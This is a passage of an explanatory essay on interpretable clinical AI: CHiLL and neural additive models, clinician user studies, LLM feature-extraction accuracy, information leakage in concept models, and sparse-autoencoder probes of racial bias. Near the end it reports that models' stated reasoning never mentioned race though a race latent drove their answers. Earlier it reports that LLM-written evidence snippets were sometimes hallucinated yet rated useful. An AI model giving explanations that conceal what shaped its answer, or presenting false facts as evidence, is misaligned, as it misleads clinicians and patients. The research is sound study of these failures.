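This is a neural additive model that combines its scores in the same way as the later CALM. The constant b_i comes from how common the diagnosis is, so a snippet's score is how much that snippet alone would shift the log odds.

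In an invented example, 10% of patients have a diagnosis, so b = −2.2. Three snippets score 2.0, 0.5 and −0.1, which average 0.8. Adding b gives z = −1.4, or a risk of 20%. With the first snippet alone, the risk would be 45%.

As the example suggests, weak snippets pull the risk back towards the baseline. McInerney and colleagues noticed that the scores of individual snippets looked inflated, possibly because strong snippets had to compensate for weak ones. They told the clinicians in their study to judge mainly whether each score pointed in the right direction.

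A patient's record can yield more snippets than anyone has time to read. The system therefore squares each snippet's three scores, averages them, and shows the snippets with the highest results first. Squaring favors a snippet that strongly supports or contradicts one diagnosis over one that is slightly relevant to all three.

The design gives up CHiLL's fixed weight for each question. BERT calculates a new score for every snippet, and nobody can follow how. In return, the clinician gets a statement they can compare with the original note.

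Four clinicians tested the system on 24 cases. They skimmed a patient's chart, which took almost three minutes on average, and estimated how likely each diagnosis was. Then they saw the predictions and rated the snippets one at a time. McInerney and colleagues compared the full system with two variants:

| Version | Snippets rated | Useful or very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the language model, ranked by risk scores | 53 | 37.8% |
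| Written by the language model, ranked by its confidence in the text | 55 | 24.2% |
| Sentences copied from the notes, ranked by risk scores | 56 | 25.6% |

The percentages are averages over the four clinicians. Three rated the full system highest and one rated it lowest, though that clinician saw only five or six snippets from each variant. With so few ratings, the full system's lead is encouraging but not secure. Most snippets were not useful even in the best version.

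A clinician also checked the 42 snippets that the language model had phrased in its own words, and found five that were wholly or partly hallucinated. One listed a bleeding colon lesion as current, though according to the report it was in the past. The clinicians had rated three of the five as useful. Snippets in plain English are easy to understand but can still be false, and these clinicians didn't always notice.

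The clinicians changed their estimates seven times after seeing the evidence. Twice they raised the likelihood of a diagnosis that appeared in the patient's later records, which is what the system is for. Both of these changes came from the variant that ranked snippets by the language model's confidence, so they don't support the full ranking method. The other five changes aren't necessarily mistakes. In one, a snippet about a history of chronic leukaemia moved a clinician from "unlikely" to "very likely" for cancer. The study counted this as unmatched because the language model that extracted diagnoses from later notes had not listed cancer. McInerney and colleagues checked how often the model's extracted diagnoses were correct, but not how many diagnoses it missed.

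The additive model's AUROC was almost as high as that of less readable models given the same input. It scored 0.733 on the snippets, compared with 0.740 for BERT, and 0.795 on full records, compared with 0.796 for Longformer, a model for long texts. Using snippets instead of full records lowered AUROC more than using the additive model did. The gap between the models on snippets was wider at the cut-off that the researchers used for a positive prediction, where the additive model caught 15.0% of the diagnoses and BERT caught 22.7%.

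### Grote's challenge

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023), a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, asks what readable models are supposed to achieve in medicine. Grote thinks opacity is a problem when it prevents people from judging whether a model will work on new patients or from knowing when to overrule it. Grote doesn't think it always is, since doctors use drugs whose workings they don't fully understand. Grote considers interpretability by design the most promising remedy, but doubts that very simple models such as regressions can solve the problem. Hybrids that combine deep learning with readable parts seem more feasible to Grote.

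CHiLL is a hybrid with an unusually simple last step, and it performed worse than BERT, which supports Grote's doubt about accuracy. The 2024 model supports the preference for hybrids, because relying more on a neural network brought its performance much closer to that of the black boxes.

Grote also points out that medical knowledge is incomplete, so an expert may not be able to tell whether an unexpected pattern is an error or a discovery. CHiLL does not solve this problem. Although pneumothorax and atelectasis are well understood, the researchers still had to guess why the weight was negative.

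Grote also complained that nobody had shown that readable models give developers better control or reduce diagnostic errors. Feng and colleagues now have a fairly convincing reply on control, since reading five questions was enough to expose a serious flaw in their data. They found the gap between campuses by comparing AUROCs, which works for a black box too, but the readable weights helped to explain it. That gap also supports Grote's case against simply testing models in trials, as regulators test drugs, because a model's accuracy may not carry over to the next hospital the way a drug's effect usually does.

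The evidence on errors is much thinner. Grote cites an experiment suggesting that even simple models can overload people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues described it in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). They asked 3,800 members of the public to estimate apartment prices using a linear regression's predictions. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some saw the coefficients. Seeing a two-feature model's coefficients helped people anticipate its predictions. Seeing coefficients didn't make people follow good predictions more closely, and it made them worse at correcting large mistakes on unusual apartments. That difference almost disappeared when the researchers flagged those apartments as unusual. If eight coefficients can distract people from the fact that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms, 105 coefficients will probably distract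 people from errors too.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, had somewhat better results with models built much like CHiLL, in which a linear step combines six readable features. In two studies with 705 members of the public, people classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, or told two species of sparrow apart. Showing the features never significantly improved overall accuracy over showing the prediction alone. With emails, it did help people resist the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, they were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the prediction. With sparrows, people who corrected the features at least once reached 86% accuracy, compared with 79% for those who saw only the prediction. However, about a third of the people who could correct the features never did, and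 those who did may have been more motivated.

Studies with clinicians are smaller or test other kinds of explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw a post-hoc heat map, but this further gain was not significant.

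Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, gave 16 clinicians a tool that shows a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. The clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence. The researchers could measure accuracy for only eight of them. It rose from 62.5% to 72.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62). Senior clinicians improved and junior ones got worse, though neither change was significant. More confidence without a clear gain in accuracy is not obviously good for patients. Because the study compared the tool with no AI, even a clear gain could have come from the predictions rather than from being able to inspect them.

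## Whether a feature measures what its question asks

A clinician who reads a CHiLL model's coefficients trusts that each feature measures what its name describes. McInerney and colleagues concede that the language model's step from a note to a number "remains opaque", and users will generally have no easy way to verify that a value reflects the feature they intended. Researchers therefore have to test the language model's answers by comparing them with a more trusted source.

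### How accurate the answers were, and are

McInerney and colleagues made two such comparisons in 2023. For the readmission task, they checked the answers against the patients' ICD codes. The answers were well above chance, though worse than those of models trained specifically to predict the codes. Some of the shortfall may come from missing codes, because hospitals often fail to code a condition that the notes describe, and a correct "yes" then counts as an error.

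For the X-ray task, the radiologist read 50 reports and marked which of the 105 features applied to each. The continuous features scored much higher here, but 50 reports is a small sample for 105 features. Some signs never appeared in the sample, so McInerney and colleagues had to leave them out when they calculated AUROC. They also had no reference for the two custom queries.

Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, put CHiLL's average F1 score at about 0.42. F1 combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that get a "yes":

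F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mukherjee and colleagues asked 46 language models about 29 conditions in 380 notes from two US hospitals. The best, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.725. About three in ten of its "yes" answers were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the cases. Its score is much higher than 0.42, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because this study used people's readings of the notes as the reference instead of billing codes. Scores also varied a lot by condition and model. The two Claude models averaged 0.93 for hypertension and 0.77 for drug abuse, while the Llama models, many of them small, averaged only 0.12 for drug abuse.

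Models did better on narrower sets of questions. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, Chen, Maddali and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models ten yes/no questions about interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that inflame or scar the lungs. The models answered from the notes of 100 patients at a Stanford clinic. Seven models matched the three specialists, who averaged 96.2% accuracy, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b reached 97.5%. The specialists' figure is probably slightly too high, because their own consensus served as the correct answer.

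Simple questions, much like CHiLL's, did poorly in early trials, so the researchers replaced each one with a list of rules, such as which scan findings count as a "yes" and which section of the note to use when two conflict. They revised the rules on ten other patients' notes until every answer was right. The language model needed no training, but writing the queries required some labelled examples and a specialist's time. The rules also change what a feature means. For example, a prescription for either of two drugs was enough for a "yes" to lung disease, which a clinician couldn't guess from the feature's name.

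Even with rules, most models scored only 80–90% on whether a patient's breathing symptoms had progressed. Some notes described more coughing in one section but a stable patient in another, and the specialists disagreed about them too. A better language model can't determine whether symptoms progressed when the record is this unclear.

In *Large Language Model Automated Extraction of Clinical Signs and Symptoms*, Schipper, Belgers and colleagues (2026) tested how extraction errors affect a prediction. They extracted 16 signs and symptoms from 236 Dutch emergency reports on abdominal pain using Qwen 2.5 14B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. The model averaged 92.9% accuracy, compared with 96.1% and 95.1% for two emergency physicians. Explaining abbreviations such as "N+" for nausea, along with other clarifications, raised its accuracy on nausea from 82% to 94%.

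The team then fed the features to an existing boosted-tree model for appendicitis and tested it on 68 patients. The AUROC was 0.911 with the language model's features and 0.917 and 0.924 with the physicians'. With less detailed prompts, it was 0.871.

That result is encouraging for prediction, but not every feature was accurate. On how the pain began, the language model was 67% accurate, compared with 96% and 98% for the physicians. In two reports that the researchers examined, the language model had answered "acute" or "gradual" although the report didn't describe the onset. The appendicitis model still did nearly as well. A model can predict well even when one feature is wrong a third of the time, but a clinician who relies on that feature to understand the prediction will sometimes be misled.

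All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Current models may well do better, although in Chen and colleagues' comparison the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less accurate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Questions that restate the outcome

An answer can be accurate without explaining anything. McInerney and colleagues give the example of using the query "Is the patient at risk of death?" to predict death. The answer will predict the outcome well, but the clinician still has to ask what in the record produced it.

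In the paper's own results, asking Flan-T5 for the outcome directly predicted death about as well as the full CHiLL model did. A linear model with that answer as its only feature, and a positive coefficient, would rank patients in the same order and so have the same AUROC. It would be the simplest model in the paper, but readers would learn nothing from it.

McInerney and colleagues recommend queries that correlate with the outcome but are distinct from it, and whose answers a clinician can check in the record where possible. A query about an enlarged heart probably meets these criteria, but one about risk of death does not, because that risk is itself a prediction. They also warn that clinicians may not check the answers even when they could.

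By this standard, CHiLL's query about whether the condition is life-threatening is doubtful. A clinician could point to septic shock in the notes, but calling a condition life-threatening is largely a judgment about whether the patient might die. Adding this query and the one about chronic illness improved the mortality predictions and concentrated the coefficients. The coefficients' entropy fell from 1.97 to 1.13 even though the model had two more features, as one would expect if a new feature took much of the weight. The query is less of a problem for predicting readmission, which is a different question from whether the patient will survive.

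In *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients*, Kiermeyer, Lenfers and colleagues (2026) used Llama 4 Scout to read notes that doctors at a German hospital wrote before treating 2,708 patients with lung cancer and 814 with colon cancer. The model extracted details such as pain and the sites where the cancer had spread, and rated each patient's physical condition and likelihood of survival from 0 to 100. The researchers gave these details and ratings, along with age, sex and tumor stage, to a large collection of decision trees that predicted survival. For lung cancer, the C-index, a version of AUROC for survival times, was 0.72, compared with 0.64 for tumor stage alone.

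The survival score was among the four most important predictors for both cancers. This may help accuracy, but the resulting explanation, "the patient is likely to survive because the survival score is high", is almost word for word an example that McInerney and colleagues give.

Other features in the study are hard to interpret because the record contains no right answer to check them against. The physical condition score correlated only modestly with doctors' own ratings of how well patients were functioning (−0.36 for lung cancer and −0.42 for colon cancer, negative because the scales run in opposite directions). The language model also labelled 73% of patients with stage I lung cancer "high-risk". Across all stages of lung cancer, that label was associated with better survival once the analysis adjusted for stage and the other features. Overlap between features might explain this, or "high-risk"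 may have been too vague to measure anything in particular.

### Information that the name leaves out

Leakage is harder to spot, because the query can look sensible. Suppose none of 100 patients has kidney disease and ten of them die. The feature's correct value is 0 for everyone, so it can't help predict who dies. But a language model might give the ten a value of 0.3 for kidney disease, because their notes are full of abnormal results, and give everyone else 0.1. A linear model could then use the feature to identify every death, and the feature's coefficient would be labelled "kidney disease".

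Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives a formal definition, which in the terms used here is:

I(inferred feature; outcome) > I(true feature; outcome)

I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is 0.47 bits, which is all the uncertainty about who would die. Turning the answers into binary features would set them all to 0 and remove the leakage.

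Leakage can occur even when the model that produces the features, like CHiLL's language model, gets no training on the outcome. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* with two neural networks. The first estimated the probability that a handwritten digit was a four and the probability that it was a five. The second used only those two numbers to predict whether the digit was odd or even. None of the images showed a four or a five, so the true answers were always "no" and the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

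The researchers finished training the first network before they started on the second, so the first was never trained to tell odd numbers from even ones. Its probabilities still carried that information because a probability also reflects how far an image is from the border between "four" and "not four", and that distance depends on what the digit looks like. Separate training stops a network from learning to encode the outcome in its answers, but it doesn't remove information the answers already contain.

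CHiLL's results on mortality fit this pattern. The AUROCs below are for the ten diagnosis queries alone, without the custom ones:

| Features | Mortality | Readmission | Phenotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred, binary | 0.699 | 0.589 | 0.651 |
| Inferred, continuous | 0.752 | 0.614 | 0.705 |
| Real ICD codes | 0.697 | 0.645 | 0.798 |

McInerney and colleagues attribute the advantage of continuous features to calibrated uncertainty, since a linear model gets more information from a 0.6 than from a flat "yes". That could explain why continuous features beat binary ones on all three tasks, but it doesn't so easily explain why they beat the real codes on mortality. If a probability reflected only doubt about whether the patient has a condition, it would be a less accurate version of the true answer and couldn't contain more information about death. The extra information could come from leakage.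 If the values rise whenever a note describes a very sick patient, the ten questions about diagnoses will also serve as a rough severity score.

This is an inference from the table, and McInerney and colleagues did not test it. A good alternative explanation is that the codes are incomplete. In the cancer study, Kiermeyer and colleagues reviewed 520 cases where the language model had reported another illness missing from the codes, and judged the model correct in 508. Flan-T5 may likewise have picked up real conditions that the coders missed. The 95% intervals for 0.752 and 0.697 also overlap slightly, and the inferred features beat the codes on only one of three tasks.

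To distinguish the two explanations, clinicians could read a sample of the notes and record which of the ten conditions each patient had. Researchers could then fit one model to those records and another to the records plus the inferred features. If the second model predicted death better, the features must contain information beyond the diagnoses. That information might be the severity of the condition, which is medically relevant but still leakage, because the query was only about whether the condition was present.

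An easier test, modeled on one by Mahinpei and colleagues, would be to ask about diseases that none of the patients has. If the answers still predicted death, they would have to be leaking other information, although the test wouldn't show how much leakage contributed to the 0.752.

Using only binary features wouldn't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless features, made by dividing the images at random. With 100 of these, a network could tell odd digits from even ones with 92% accuracy if the features were continuous and 78% if they were binary. With ten, the figures were 83% and 73%. CHiLL uses notes and a linear model, so the size of the effect could be quite different, but longer lists of questions probably allow more leakage.

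### A defence of leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers are wrong to treat all leakage as a fault. Lists of features are usually incomplete, so a model that receives only pure answers will miss things that matter. In one test, a model without leakage identified bird species from 22 features with 47.6% accuracy, while a model with an additional unlabelled channel reached 73.3%. The leaky model still used the named features in much the same way. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species matched those of the model without leakage, close to the 4.45 that matched between two training runs of the model without leakage. Correcting the leaky model's features by hand also improved its predictions.

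But Espinosa Zarlenga defends only "benign" leakage, in which the extra information stays separate from the part that represents the named feature, so a user can correct the feature without disturbing the rest. CHiLL can't separate the two because each feature is a single number. If a clinician corrects "kidney disease" from 0.3 to 0, that also deletes any information the 0.3 carried about how sick the patient was, and the predicted risk may fall when it shouldn't. A design closer to the benign kind would use plain yes/no answers and add a separate, labelled term for everything else in the notes. Clinicians could then at least see how much of a prediction didn't come from the answers to their questions.

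Espinosa Zarlenga also sets aside the worry that leaky models will learn shortcuts, meaning correlations that don't hold elsewhere, arguing that this is a problem for neural networks in general. That is a fair point about where the problem comes from, but it is less help to a hospital, where shortcuts like the one linking asthma to low risk are one of the main reasons to want a readable model.

### Looking inside the language model

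Race, for example, should not affect many clinical answers, and reading the coefficients won't reveal whether it has. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for information about race inside two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a language model's internal numbers into a long list of values called latents. Only a few latents are active at a time, and ideally each corresponds to a concept that people recognise.

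Ahsan and Wallace ran discharge summaries from Black and white patients through the models and trained a logistic regression to predict race from the latents. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. The most predictive latent in each model responded to phrases such as "African American", as one would hope. In the smaller model it also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration, and the larger model had similar associations.

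To test whether this latent affected the models' answers, they artificially increased it while the models read 500 summaries and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. This is a yes/no question about a note, like a CHiLL query. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the latents for white patients changed it by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models also had to give their reasoning, but none of it mentioned race, so these explanations would not have exposed the problem.

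Because the increase was artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often race affects answers about ordinary notes. For a more natural test, Ahsan and Wallace wrote "African-American" or "white" into otherwise identical notes and measured the gap between the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no". CHiLL's continuous feature depends on exactly this gap:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

When the larger model judged the risk of uterine fibroids, the gap was 0.51 higher for Black patients, which would move a CHiLL feature from 0.50 to 0.62. Fibroids are more common in Black women, but the model's task was to judge from the patient's own history. In the other four tests the difference was between 0.15 and 0.20, which would move the same feature by about 0.04 or 0.05. One of those differences was in the opposite direction.

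Switching off race-related latents worked well only in a simple setting. When Ahsan and Wallace asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the latent reduced it to 46%. On realistic notes, switching off all the race-related latents changed the gap between "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better, reducing the bias in four of the five tests, though it overcorrected for cocaine abuse.

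Ahsan and Wallace suspect that race is more entangled with clinical concepts in realistic notes, so that removing one may damage the other. They point out that the tool would defeat its purpose if users had to check whether an apparently clinical concept was really a proxy for race. Leakage creates the same problem for CHiLL's users.

Wallace told Northeastern University that using language models safely in health care probably requires better methods of interpreting them. In a 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Wallace left open whether existing methods are useful in practice. The work with Ahsan supports that caution, because the autoencoder exposed a troubling association, but adding one sentence to the prompt did more to correct it in realistic notes.
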